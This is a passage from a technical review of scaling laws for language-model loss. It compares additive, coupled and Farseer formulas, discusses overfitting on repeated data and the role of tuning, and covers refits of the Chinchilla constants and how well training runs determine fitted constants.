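With the constants fitted to the runs by Muennighoff's group, this best size is about 700 million parameters for one billion unique tokens and grows as D^0.72. Doubling the model from that size raises the predicted loss only slightly, from 3.00 to 3.06 nats, but making it ten times larger raises the loss to 3.93. In the 2020 formula, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 2.81 to 2.76. Because the text and tokenizers differ, the loss values are not comparable between the two formulas, only the directions of change.

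For 100 million unique tokens, the formula gives a best model size of about 130 million parameters. This is close to the result from Muennighoff's group, who measured the lowest losses at roughly 140 to 420 million parameters.

The overfitting term resembles something already in the 2020 formula. There, with ample data, the fraction by which overfitting raises the loss is proportional to N^0.74/D. Bryant and Liu leave both exponents free, so their fits offer a check on the 1/D requirement and on the N^0.74 rule for data needs:

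| Experiment with repeated data | γ (parameters) | δ (unique data) | γ/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, web text | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| TinyStories | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Darcy | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 2020 formula, ample data | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

For web text, the 95 percent interval for δ is 0.69 to 1.61, which includes 1. In the other four experiments, the intervals lie entirely above or below 1. This counts against 1/D as a general law for overfitting, but the test is imperfect. The argument for 1/D applies to datasets large enough that overfitting is slight, while these experiments fit a single power law to both large datasets and ones as small as 10 images or 10,000 tokens.

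The ratio γ/δ is 0.93 for web text. To keep the overfitting term constant, a model with 8 times the parameters would need about 7 times the unique text, compared with 5 times under the 2020 rule. (The comparison is loose because the 2020 rule fixes overfitting as a fraction of the loss. If overfitting were measured in nats, the exponent on N would be 0.66.) This gap means little. The fit to these runs was just as good when Bryant and Liu forced γ and δ to be equal, so the runs cannot distinguish 0.93 from 1 and are unlikely to rule out the 2020 rule's 0.74.

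In the other four experiments, overfitting hardly depends on model size. For 2.2 million unique TinyStories tokens, the fitted constants imply a best model size of several hundred million parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model trained. So for language, the evidence that larger models do much worse on fixed data comes mainly from Muennighoff's runs, which used nearly the same regularization for every model size.

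### Whether tuning removes the rise

Muennighoff et al. and Kim et al. both point out that in the 2020 paper's own measurements, the loss rises for the largest models when they are trained on little data. Kaplan et al. had assumed that a larger model should never do worse if equally well trained. Their experiments used a fixed dropout rate, which may explain the rise.

The experiments by Kim's group show that the effect of model size on loss with repeated data depends heavily on how the models are trained. For 200 million unique tokens, the constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to Muennighoff's runs imply that going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters raises the loss by about 0.7 nats. Kim's group tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size but kept the usual weight decay of 0.1. In their runs, the same increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, although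 the loss rose between the two largest sizes. The text and tokenizers also differed, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

The group then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. The steadily falling loss now followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions.

The largest model had 7 parameters per unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. In the theory of linear regression, too, optimally tuned regularization makes the loss fall steadily with model size, even where it would otherwise rise.

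Stronger weight decay alone did not remove overfitting in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient of their penalty by about 70 percent. The remaining overfitting is unsurprising, because they used the same weight decay and learning rate for all model sizes and did not stop training early. Strong weight decay raised the loss of single-epoch runs at every compute budget and helped only when the data was repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, the best configuration with strong weight decay had a loss 0.13 nats lower than the best one with standard weight decay.

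Regularization also changed the exponents. For a fixed number of epochs, keeping the penalty constant requires unique data to grow as N^1.57 with standard weight decay and as N^0.96 with strong weight decay. These exponents aren't directly comparable with the N^0.74 in Kaplan et al. (2020), which assumes early stopping, but a rule for how much data a model needs evidently holds only for the training recipe used to derive it.

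This evidence suggests that the rise in loss comes mostly from tuning. It would be hard to argue that the rise is intrinsic to larger models, because a large model can in principle imitate a smaller one, and Muennighoff's group notes that removing the excess parameters is itself an extreme form of regularization. Bryant and Liu say that their constants apply to one training recipe, and for someone who keeps that recipe while enlarging the model, there is a size beyond which loss rises. The 2020 formula describes the results of better training than some of its own experiments achieved. However, Kim's group has confirmed the steady decline in loss only up to 1.4 billion parameters and 1.6 billion unique tokens.

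Their curve also gives an estimate of how quickly the loss approaches its limit as a model grows on fixed data. In the 2020 formula, the excess over that limit shrinks as N^−0.74 once the model is large, and in the additive law it shrinks as N^−0.34. The measured exponent of 1.02 is closer to the 2020 formula's 0.74. This is weak support because the exponent comes from fitting three constants to four models, but it suggests that extra parameters affect the loss differently when data are scarce.

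In the 2020 formula, the loss of an infinitely large model depends only on the dataset. Results from Kim and colleagues indicate that it also depends on how models are trained and combined. On the same 200 million tokens, their best loss with standard training was 3.75 nats. With tuned weight decay, they extrapolated a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the extrapolated limit to 3.17.

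They repeated this with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and fitted a power law with a floor to the results of each method. The exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. Better training therefore had much the same effect as a larger dataset, by a factor of 2.3 with weight decay and 5.2 with averaging added. Each curve was fitted to only four dataset sizes, and two of the three used extrapolated losses. If the pattern holds, the training recipe mainly changes the constant corresponding to D_c and barely changes the exponent on unique data.

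## Formulas that restore the interaction between parameters and data

The additive law implies that a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it trains on. Four training runs are enough to test this: a small and a large model, each with a short and a long run. Suppose they end with these invented losses, in nats:

| | Short run | Long run | Gain from the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
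| Small model | 2.13 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| Large model | 2.00 | 1.82 | 0.18 |

An additive law requires the two gains to be equal. In this example the large model gains 0.05 nats more from the extra text, so parameters and data interact.

The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is the same test for very small steps. If L = f(N) + g(D) + E, the derivative with respect to N is f′(N), which does not depend on D, so the mixed derivative is zero. This holds for any floor E and any f and g, whether or not they are power laws. A negative mixed derivative means that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more data, while a positive one would mean that they lower it less.

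When parameters and data interact, the errors of an additive fit follow a recognizable pattern. The best additive fit to the four losses above misses each by 0.013 nats. It is too high where the model and the run are both small or both large, and too low where one is small and the other large. Over a grid of runs, these errors form a saddle and are largest in the corners, so the fit can look excellent in the middle.

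The additive law was still a common working assumption in early 2026. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), for example, treats it as correct in practice and cites substantial evidence for it. The paper lists the 2020 formula and a newer one, Farseer, among the alternatives.

### A separate data curve for every model size

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced Farseer in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 language models and released the results, which later studies have reused. Their main grid has models of 21 sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens.

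One test of the additive law measured, for each model size, how much the loss fell between runs whose token counts differed by a factor of √2. Taking this difference removes the loss floor and any term that depends only on N. Under an additive law, the difference at a given D would be the same for all model sizes, but it varied systematically with N.

At every model size, the difference followed a power law in D. The group therefore gave each size its own data curve:

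L(N,D) = F(N) + G(N)/D^h(N).

Each of F, G and h is the exponential of a constant times a power of N plus another constant, which makes nine constants in all. In the published fit, the exponent h falls from about 0.42 at 200 million parameters to 0.21 at 6.4 billion. The coefficient G also changes, and together these changes make larger models gain more from extra text. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.04 bits per character for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest.

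Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the formula on six runs outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the size of the largest model used for fitting. The average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the additive law. They also found that leaving embeddings out of N, as Kaplan's group had, reduced the error for the 25.1-billion-parameter model by more than three quarters.

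Farseer's nine constants are hard to fit. Ordinary regression on all of them at once gave errors about ten times as large as the group's own stepwise method, even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting values. The formula also has a problem as the number of parameters grows without limit. The exponent h goes to zero, and the predicted loss approaches 0.002 bits per character for a dataset of any size. No practical model comes near this limit, but Farseer therefore lacks the kind of data curve that Kaplan and colleagues required.

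### The coupled law and the sign of its interaction

In August 2026 Videau and colleagues, at Meta, proposed a formula with six constants, one more than the additive law:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

To find its mixed derivative, write u for the sum in brackets. Differentiating with respect to N gives

∂L/∂N = −k × u^(k−1) × αA/N^(α+1).

D appears only in u, and ∂u/∂D = −βB/D^(β+1). Differentiating again therefore gives

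∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) × u^(k−2) × [αA/N^(α+1)] × [βB/D^(β+1)].

Every factor except k−1 is positive, so the mixed derivative has the same sign as k−1. It is negative for k between 0 and 1, zero for k = 1, where the formula becomes the additive law, and positive for k above 1. It is negative when k is below 1 because u^k is then steepest near zero. More data reduces u, so the same reduction in the parameter term lowers the loss by more.

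The most obvious interaction term to add to the additive law is a product, H/(N^μ × D^ν), but the resulting formula would predict that adding parameters to a large enough model trained on little data raises the loss. The product's mixed derivative has the sign of H, so a negative interaction requires a negative H. The term is then negative and shrinks toward zero as N grows, which increases the loss. From their estimates of the mixed derivative, Videau's group put μ at about 0.1, so this increase would fade more slowly than the benefit from A/N^α. The coupled law avoids this problem because its loss falls with N and with D for any positive k.

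Like the additive law, the coupled law is a scaling function once the floor is subtracted:

L − E = (A/N^α)^k × (1 + z)^k, with z = (B/A) × N^α/D^β.

The constant k sets the shape of the common curve.

### How far apart the additive and coupled laws can be

A fair comparison gives both laws the same floor and the same two separate curves. Let a be the reducible loss that a shortage of parameters alone would leave, and b the reducible loss from a shortage of data alone. In the coupled law, a = (A/N^α)^k and b = (B/D^β)^k. With both shortages present, the two laws predict

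additive: a + b  
coupled: (a^(1/k) + b^(1/k))^k.

The table uses invented values, with k = 0.4 and a = 0.30 nats:

| b | Additive | Coupled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.52 |

To find the largest possible ratio, let t = b/a and take b to be the smaller of the two, so that t is at most 1. The ratio is

(1 + t)/(1 + t^(1/k))^k.

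The ratio's derivative has the sign of 1 − t^(1/k − 1), which is positive until t reaches 1. The ratio therefore rises from 1, when only one shortage matters, to 2/2^k = 2^(1−k), when both matter equally. This maximum is 1.5 for k = 0.41 and 1.17 for k = 0.77. At k = 1, the two shortages add up in full. As k approaches zero, the maximum approaches 2 and the coupled law becomes the larger of a and b, so only the worse shortage counts.

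Real fits differ by much less than these factors because fitting the additive law's constants to the measured losses spreads the disagreement over the grid, and because the floor makes up a large part of the total loss. The remaining error is a few percent in the corners of the grid.

### Evidence from two grids of runs

Videau's group fitted the coupled law to 404 of the Farseer runs and to their own grid of 134 runs, which span 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. An appendix lists only 125 runs for this second grid. They chose the learning rate and batch size for each run with a formula for near-optimal values, because badly tuned runs can distort the apparent interaction. In both grids, D is the number of tokens seen.

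They first estimated derivatives from the Farseer runs without assuming any scaling law. Around each run, they fitted a polynomial to the nearest runs, weighted by closeness, and took the derivatives from its coefficients. In these estimates, ten times the data raises the benefit of a small increase in parameters by about 35 percent, and ten times the parameters raises the benefit of a small increase in data by about 17 percent. Both effects are easy to overlook because ten times the parameters cuts the benefit of each further parameter about twentyfold. But the mixed derivative was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, as the coupled law requires for k below 1.

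The sizes of the two effects also fit the formula. In the coupled law, they depend on k, α, β, and the shares of the bracketed sum that come from parameters and from data. Because these shares must add up to one, the measured effects and the fitted α and β imply a k of about 0.45, compared with 0.41 from the direct fit to the Farseer runs. The check is only partly independent, because α and β come from that same fit.

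The fit to the group's own grid gave k = 0.31. To compare predictions, the group held out some runs: a random selection from within the grid, the largest models, the longest runs, and a few runs that were both larger and longer. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Runs | Formula | Within the grid | Larger models | Longer runs | Larger and longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
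| Farseer | Farseer | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Own grid | Additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Own grid | Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Own grid | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The most striking comparison, 5.17 against 0.70 percent, comes from only three runs. On the seven equivalent Farseer runs, the coupled law's advantage is smaller than the variation between repeated fits. The columns for larger models and longer runs are better evidence, because they cover 36 and 66 runs on the Farseer grid, and the coupled law cuts the error on those runs by more than half.

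The additive law explains 99.5 percent of the variance among held-out runs within the Farseer grid. Such a figure is weak evidence of how well a formula will extrapolate, because most of the variance comes from the broad decline in loss that both formulas capture.

Farseer's poor results here are surprising, given that its developers reported an error of 0.50 percent. Videau and colleagues fitted all three formulas with the same general method, which suits Farseer badly, but they say that Farseer's own stepwise method was not significantly better in most of their tests. They also excluded the largest models and longest runs from the fitting, so the formula had to extrapolate further. The comparison shows that more constants do not guarantee better predictions, but it leaves open how well Farseer performs on a complete grid with its own fitting method.

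### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

In a square grid of model sizes and training lengths, most of the compute goes to large models trained for a long time. Videau and colleagues tried leaving those runs out. They kept the smallest models at all training lengths, which show the effect of data, and the shortest runs at all model sizes, which show the effect of parameters. The runs they kept form an L when plotted.

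An additive law can only combine the two edges by adding up their gains. In the invented example at the start of this section, it would start from 2.13 nats, subtract 0.13 for the larger model and 0.13 for the longer run, and predict 1.87 nats for the large model's long run. The actual loss is 1.82. The gap grows with the distance from the edges, as the errors on runs beyond the grid in both directions show:

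| Runs used for fitting | Compute (operations) | Additive law | Coupled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 5.0 × 10^22 | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Farseer, L-shape | 5.1 × 10^21 | 9.82% | 1.51% |
| Own grid, full | 3.1 × 10^21 | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Own grid, L-shape | 6.5 × 10^20 | 14.63% | 1.15% |

The L-shape saves about 90 percent of the compute on the Farseer grid and about 80 percent on the group's own grid. Fitted to the L alone, the coupled law still predicts these runs better than the additive law fitted to the full grid. But the method relies heavily on the formula. The L includes no long runs of large models, so the fit has to estimate k from how the loss curves along the edges. If the real interaction had a different shape, the error would appear in the missing corner.

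Developers often use a simpler forecasting method. They fix the number of tokens per parameter, train a series of small models at that ratio, and extend the curve of loss against compute. Videau's group tested this method at 14 ratios from the Farseer grid, holding out the eight runs that used the most compute at each ratio. Fitting a separate power law to each ratio gave an average error of 0.99 percent, compared with 0.60 percent for a single coupled law covering all ratios, 0.80 percent for Farseer and 2.34 percent for the additive law. The separate power laws did slightly better than the coupled law only at ratios between 10 and 40, close to the usual recommendation. The additive law's error was highest in that range, at 3.47 percent, even though those ratios lie in the middle of the grid.

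### A test on the OpenEuroLLM models

In the same month, a second group tested the coupled law on different text and models. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained six sizes of model, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters including embeddings, on up to 300 billion tokens of filtered web text. The work was preparation for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to develop open language models.

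They controlled for tuning more directly than Videau's group. For every pairing of model size and training length, they tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size and kept the lowest loss. Poor tuning at the extremes of the grid is therefore unlikely to have caused any interaction they found.

The additive law fitted intermediate sizes and training lengths well but failed at the extremes. As runs got longer, it increasingly underestimated the loss of small models and overestimated that of large ones, producing the saddle pattern again. Fitting the coupled law gave k = 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03.

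Ajroldi's group kept the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the fitting. The root-mean-square error of the predictions for it was 0.0174 nats with the additive law and 0.0056 with the coupled law. The losses of five runs of a small model that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, so the coupled law's error was about twice the noise between seeds and the additive law's was more than six times that noise. The extrapolation was modest, since the largest model used for fitting had 983 million parameters, over half as many as the held-out model.

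The group also considered a product term for the interaction and rejected it for the same reason as Videau and colleagues.

### Older formulas with a sum inside a power

Two groups had used related formulas before 2026. Droppo and Elibol kept the bracket of the 2020 formula for their speech models and put the floor inside it:

L(N,D) = [E^(1/k) + (N_C/N)^(α_N/k) + (D_C/D)^(α_D/k)]^k, with k = 0.0136.

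Because the outer exponent is so small, the loss is almost exactly equal to the largest of the floor, the parameter curve and the data curve. Even if all three were equal, the loss would be only 1.5 percent higher than each. A shortage of parameters or data therefore has almost no effect until its curve rises above the floor. But in the coupled law, the floor is outside the bracket, so any shortage raises the loss.

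D also has a similar meaning in this formula to the one it has in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Droppo and Elibol measured D in hours of distinct speech, and trained each model until its held-out loss began to rise or the model had received 1.5 million updates.

The coupled law itself appeared in early 2025, in *Distillation Scaling Laws* by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. To find out when distillation works better than ordinary training, they needed a formula for the loss of ordinarily trained models, so they used the coupled law. Fitting all six of its constants to 73 runs gave k = 0.452, with a 90 percent interval of 0.442 to 0.461.

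They mentioned in a footnote that this form fitted and extrapolated significantly better than fixing k at 1, as in the additive law, or β at 1, as in the 2020 formula. They suggested that their method of carrying learning rates over from small models to large ones might be the reason. But they published no comparison of the three forms, and the interaction was not their subject. Their result is still useful evidence, because they obtained a k well below 1 more than a year before the coupled law was studied in its own right.

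### What the 2020 exponent of 0.103 means beside 0.4

The 2020 formula is the coupled law with E = 0, β = 1 and k = α_D. The table lists its constants alongside those of the later fits. The separate curves for parameters and data have exponents kα and kβ, which describe how the reducible loss falls when only that quantity is limited.

| Fit | k | Inner exponents (N, D) | Separate curves (N, D) | Floor |
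|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.103 | 0.74, 1 | 0.076, 0.103 | None |
| Busbridge and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.18, 0.19 | 1.22 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.41 | 0.32, 0.39 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.31 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.23, 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.49, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.14 | 1.03 |

The missing floor may explain much of the difference between an outer exponent of 0.103 and one of 0.4, which would otherwise suggest a much stronger interaction at 0.103. Suppose that the floor is 1.7 nats and that a shortage of parameters alone, or of data alone, would add 0.5, for a loss of 2.20 in either case. With both shortages and k = 0.4, the coupled law gives 1.7 + 0.5 × 2^0.4 = 2.36. A formula without a floor multiplies the whole loss by 2^k, so going from 2.20 to the same 2.36 requires k = 0.10.

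The same reasoning explains why Kaplan and colleagues could not have added their two separate curves. Their joint formula predicts a loss of 2.76 nats for 100 million parameters with unlimited data, and 2.74 nats for one billion unique tokens with unlimited parameters. The sum is 5.50, whereas the joint formula gives 2.96 for that model size and dataset together. Neither curve has a separate term for the floor, the loss that remains because text is unpredictable, so adding the curves counts that loss twice. The additive law became possible only once Rosenfeld's and Hoffmann's groups had separated the floor from the rest of the loss.

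The newer fits do not support the other distinctive feature of the 2020 formula, the exponent of exactly 1 on D. With plenty of data, the coupled law's remaining excess loss shrinks as 1/D^β, with a fitted β between 0.35 and 0.63. This does not refute the original argument, which concerned reusing a finite dataset. In the newer language-model studies, D counts tokens seen, mostly or entirely in a single pass, so they restore the shape of the 2020 formula without testing its claims about overfitting.

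### Opposite advice from the same runs

Because k does not move the compute-optimal point, the best number of tokens per parameter scales with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), as in the additive law. It rises with compute if α > β and falls if α < β.

For the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues found an exponent of −0.11, which means that the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute increases. They also located the optimum from estimated derivatives alone, by finding where a 1 percent increase in parameters lowers the loss as much as a 1 percent increase in data. Two methods of estimating the derivatives gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, while the additive law gave +0.03. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the optimum is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and between 20 and 40 under the coupled law and the derivative estimates.

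Li, Zheng and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their runs. In their formula, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. They pointed out that this agrees with how developers trained recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. That agreement is weak evidence about the optimum for training because, as Busbridge and colleagues explain, developers have a reason to train small models on far more text than is optimal, since small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The derivative estimates do not depend on either formula and favour a falling ratio within the measured range, but they may not hold for compute budgets thousands of times larger.

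Whether the ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute also differs between datasets. On the group's own grid, α is larger than β, so the ratio rises. The constants from Ajroldi and colleagues also imply a rise, with an exponent of about 0.17. So including an interaction between parameters and data does not determine in general whether large models need more tokens per parameter.

### Weak interactions and an undetermined floor

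The interaction is much weaker in two other sets of runs that Videau's group examined. On 245 of the measurements behind the Chinchilla paper, the coupled law gives k = 0.77. It predicts the longest runs slightly better than the additive law does (0.51 percent error against 0.63 percent) but the largest model slightly worse (1.28 percent against 1.16 percent). Hoffmann and colleagues therefore had little reason to prefer a more complicated formula on those data.

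The other set consists of 117 models that the Farseer project trained on programming code. Here k is 0.77 for the full grid and 0.90 for the L-shape. On the full grid, the coupled law still reduces the error for longer runs from 0.60 to 0.26 percent, but both errors are small. On the L-shape, the Farseer formula is the most accurate for both larger models and longer runs.

Videau and colleagues suspect that training recipes explain part of the variation in k. A poorly tuned grid could hide an interaction, and Hoffmann's group, unlike the newer studies, did not tune the learning rate and batch size for each run. This explanation works less well for the code models, which come from the same project as the text models with k = 0.41. The kind of data probably matters as well.

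Another difficulty is that k and the floor can partly compensate for each other, because both affect how the loss curve flattens at large scale. A lower k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly, and a slow decline over a limited range looks much like an approach to a floor. The coupled law therefore gives a lower floor than the additive law in every dataset. The floor drops from 1.75 to 1.14 nats on the group's own grid, and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer text runs.

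Measured losses may do little to determine the floor, as an invented example shows. One curve has a floor of 1.0 nat and a reducible loss of 1.5 nats that shrinks by 29 percent with every tenfold increase in scale. Another has a floor of 1.2 nats and a reducible loss of 1.3 nats that shrinks by 35 percent. Both start at 2.50 nats, and they never differ by more than about 0.02 nats over a thousandfold increase in scale, although their floors differ by 0.2 nats.

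Videau and colleagues do not take 0.03 as evidence that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to stop falling, so their measurements determine the total loss but not how much of it is a floor and how much is a slowly shrinking remainder.

This also makes it harder to compare k between datasets. The fit to the code models has a high k and a floor of 0.60, while the fit to the text models has a low k and almost no floor. Part of the apparent difference in interaction could come from where each fit placed the floor. The mixed derivative does not depend on the floor, so estimating it for the code runs, as Videau's group did for the text runs, would help show how much of the difference is real.

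## How well training runs determine the constants

Two sets of constants can give almost the same loss for every model in an experiment but quite different losses for the much larger model that the researchers want to forecast. The trade-off between k and the floor is one example of this problem. How far the forecasts differ depends on which runs the researchers chose and how carefully they fitted the formula.

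### The Chinchilla constants, refitted

Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the losses behind their additive law with one coloured dot per run. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data for 245 of the more than 400 runs from this plot. The PDF stores the plot as vector graphics, so they could calculate each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot, and its loss to within about 0.01 nats from the dot's colour. They left five of the recovered runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, out of the main fit.

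The same formula and nearly the same procedure then gave different constants (the original values here are the unrounded ones):

| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Rounding β to 0.28 caused part of the problem. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13 percent, or 0.04 nats, which is twice the usual difference in loss between runs with different random seeds. Restoring the missing digits removes most of the misfit.

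The rest arose because the optimizer, the program that adjusts the constants to reduce the fitting error, stopped too early. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, and the average was so small that further improvements fell below the optimizer's threshold for continuing. The group has confirmed this.

The same fault explains why the confidence intervals from Hoffmann's group were so narrow. The group reported that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the original width. Such intervals narrow with the square root of the number of runs, so one as narrow as the original would have required roughly 600,000 runs. Hoffmann's group had estimated the interval by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data, but each refit also stopped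 near its starting values, so the estimates barely varied.

B is five times as large in the refit, yet the two sets of constants agree closely within the range of the data:

| Model and constants | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens, original | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.53 |
| The same, refit | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
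| Chinchilla, original | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

For the smaller model, the refit lowers the data term by 0.12 nats and raises the floor by the same amount, so the predicted loss does not change. For Chinchilla, which is larger than any model in the fit, the predictions differ by 0.05 nats.

The effect on the recommended allocation is larger. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and theirs about 20. For Gopher's compute, the best model size rises from 40 billion parameters to 72 billion, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla with almost exactly this allocation. So the third method's odd recommendation came from a faulty fit, and the additive formula is consistent with the other two methods.

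For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the refit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. When the group put the five excluded runs back, B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.45. But β/(α+β) stayed at 0.51, and the recommended number of tokens per parameter rose only to about 26. The runs therefore determine the allocation much better than they determine B.

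Such sensitivity is common. A survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and which optimization method they use. Their own analyses showed that changing these details can change a study's conclusions, including the best number of tokens per parameter. The range of token-to-parameter ratios among the runs also matters, and a better optimizer cannot make up for a poor range.

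### When both terms fall together

Suppose every run uses r tokens per parameter, so that D = rN. The additive law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β.

Both terms now depend on N alone, and only the gap between α and β tells them apart. If the exponents are equal, the formula shrinks to

L = E + (A + B/r^α)/N^α.

No number of runs at this ratio can then show how much of the bracket comes from A and how much from B.

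The 2020 formula has the same weakness when α_N = α_D. With both exponents at 0.1 and 20 unique tokens per parameter, it becomes

L = [(N_c + D_c/20)/N]^0.1.

Only the sum N_c + D_c/20 affects the loss. It equals 2 × 10^13 for N_c = 10^13 and D_c = 2 × 10^14, and also for N_c = 1.5 × 10^13 and D_c = 10^14. For a model with one billion parameters, the two pairs predict these losses:

| Unique tokens per parameter | N_c = 10^13, D_c = 2 × 10^14 | N_c = 1.5 × 10^13, D_c = 10^14 |
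|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.19 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| 200 | 2.54 | 2.62 |

The two pairs of constants give the same predicted loss at 20 tokens per parameter for models of any size, so both would fit runs at that ratio equally well. At 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 3.5 percent, or 0.09 nats, which is more than four times the noise between seeds. The first pair predicts a larger gain from more text because it implies that data accounts for half of the shortage at 20 tokens per parameter, compared with a quarter under the second.

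For the coupled law, the ambiguity is worse. With equal inner exponents and D = rN,

L = E + (A + B/r^α)^k / N^(kα).

In this case, k and α appear only as a product in the exponent on N, so the runs cannot determine k either. A series of models trained at one ratio of data to parameters then gives no evidence about whether parameters and data interact.

Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters does not always make it possible to separate the additive law's two coefficients, A and B. Kricheli and colleagues prove that, for given exponents, the coefficients stay inseparable if D^β is proportional to N^α in every run. The additive law prescribes this same relationship for the best use of compute, where α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Training every model at its own optimum therefore keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion, even if the number of tokens per parameter changes between runs.

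### The condition number

In practice the exponents are rarely exactly equal, so the runs contain some information about each coefficient. Kricheli and colleagues measure how much with the condition number. When it is large, changing A and B together in one way raises the fitting error steeply from its minimum, while changing them in another way hardly raises it. The runs then determine one combination of A and B well and another badly.

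The condition number is the steepest curvature at the lowest point divided by the shallowest. Its square root is the ratio of the uncertainty in the worst-determined combination of constants to the uncertainty in the best-determined one. This ratio is 10 when the condition number is 100, and 100 when it is 10,000.

For runs at a single ratio, the condition number for A and B grows as 1/(α − β)². The rounded Chinchilla exponents differ by 0.06, which gives a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for the model sizes that Kricheli's group used. The refitted exponents differ by 0.018, which makes the condition number about ten times larger.

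Those figures apply when α, β and E are already known. When the fit includes all five constants, the condition number grows roughly as the sixth power of 1/(α − β). For a gap of 0.06 between α and β, the group calculates that the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient A + B/r^α.

### How much spread is enough

Using several ratios separates the terms, because the data term changes with the ratio while the parameter term does not. Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that one can apply before training anything. Take the planned ratios r, calculate r^−β for each, and find the variance of these values. The design passes if

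variance of r^−β ≥ (1 + average of r^−2β)² / target,

where the target is the highest acceptable condition number. They use a target of 100.

If β = 0.28, a design with ratios of 20 and 400 gives r^−β values of 0.43 and 0.19. Their variance is 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes. A design with ratios of 20 and 100 fails because the variance of r^−β is 0.0061, below the threshold of 0.0128. A design with a single ratio has zero variance, so it fails for any target.

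Adding intermediate ratios reduces the variance, which can make a set of runs fail when it would otherwise pass. The group therefore recommends two widely separated ratios, with the same model sizes and the same number of runs at each. A third ratio is useful mainly for checking whether the formula has the right shape.

The test is only a rough screen, because it ignores the model sizes and its estimate of the condition number can be several times too high or too low. For ratios of 20 and 100, the exact value for the group's training sizes is 80, so this design meets the target after all. The condition number also depends on the units used to count data, and the group's verdicts are for data counted in tokens. The group advises using the test for a first selection and then calculating the exact value for the planned runs.

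### About 1,900 small models

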